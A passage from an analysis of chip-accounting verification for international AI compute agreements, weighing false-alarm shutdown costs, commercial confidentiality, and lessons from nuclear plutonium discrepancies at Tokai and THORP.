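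False alarms could cost far more than inspections if they lead to shutdowns. Baker and colleagues use a price of $2 an hour for an H100 in one of their calculations. At that price, switching off a million chips for ten days would cost $480 million. If the chance of a false alarm were 5% a year, the expected annual cost would be $24 million. If inspectors tested a balance every two weeks and allowed a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, they would average 1.3 false alarms a year, at a cost of about $620 million. A shutdown should therefore require evidence of misuse at the declared site, not just a large MUF.

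### Confidentiality and false accusations

Frequent closings also reveal more about a country's AI industry. A rival could use yearly totals to estimate how fast the stock is growing. Balances closed every two weeks at each site would show which company had just received 40,000 chips and how many had failed. Baker argues that secrecy about locations need not be an insurmountable obstacle, since nearly all states have disclosed their nuclear energy sites and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. But disclosing a location once is a smaller concession than reporting every delivery.

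Baker and colleagues suggest limiting routine tests of AI computing to a yes-or-no answer and revealing more only when a finding is ambiguous. Closings could work the same way. A technical body would see the serial numbers and site balances, while the other parties would learn only whether the MUF had crossed the threshold. This would protect commercial information, but it would require every party to trust the technical body. Governments might also be reluctant to act on an alarm whose details they could not see.

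A discrepancy can do political damage even when nobody has taken anything. In January 2003, when the Tokai figure was still 206 kg, Dawn reported that enough plutonium for 25 nuclear bombs was unaccounted for, although the same article attributed most of the shortfall to measurement problems and miscalculations. The IAEA maintained that nobody had diverted any plutonium. After the 70 kg discrepancy at the fuel plant became public in 1994, a Japanese nuclear physicist asked why his country could "get away with this" when North Korea faced criticism over smaller amounts. Officials had added to the suspicion by leaving the discrepancy out of their plutonium totals until an outside group asked about it.

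THORP shows the opposite danger, since staff there explained away a real loss. A chip agreement would have to guard against both mistakes. The technical body could keep an alarm confidential during the ten-day investigation, but be required to report it afterward if nobody had found the chips or proved an innocent cause. A fixed date would protect an honest country from early headlines and prevent a dishonest one from keeping the question open until its training run was finished.

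Some cases will remain ambiguous on that date. Baker and colleagues suggest applying a partial penalty in such cases, or the full penalty with some probability, so that a country cannot build up a large violation from many doubtful ones. That might deter repeated small thefts, but it would also punish honest countries with poor records. A fairer first step would be to require countries with repeated unexplained shortfalls to accept and pay for larger samples.
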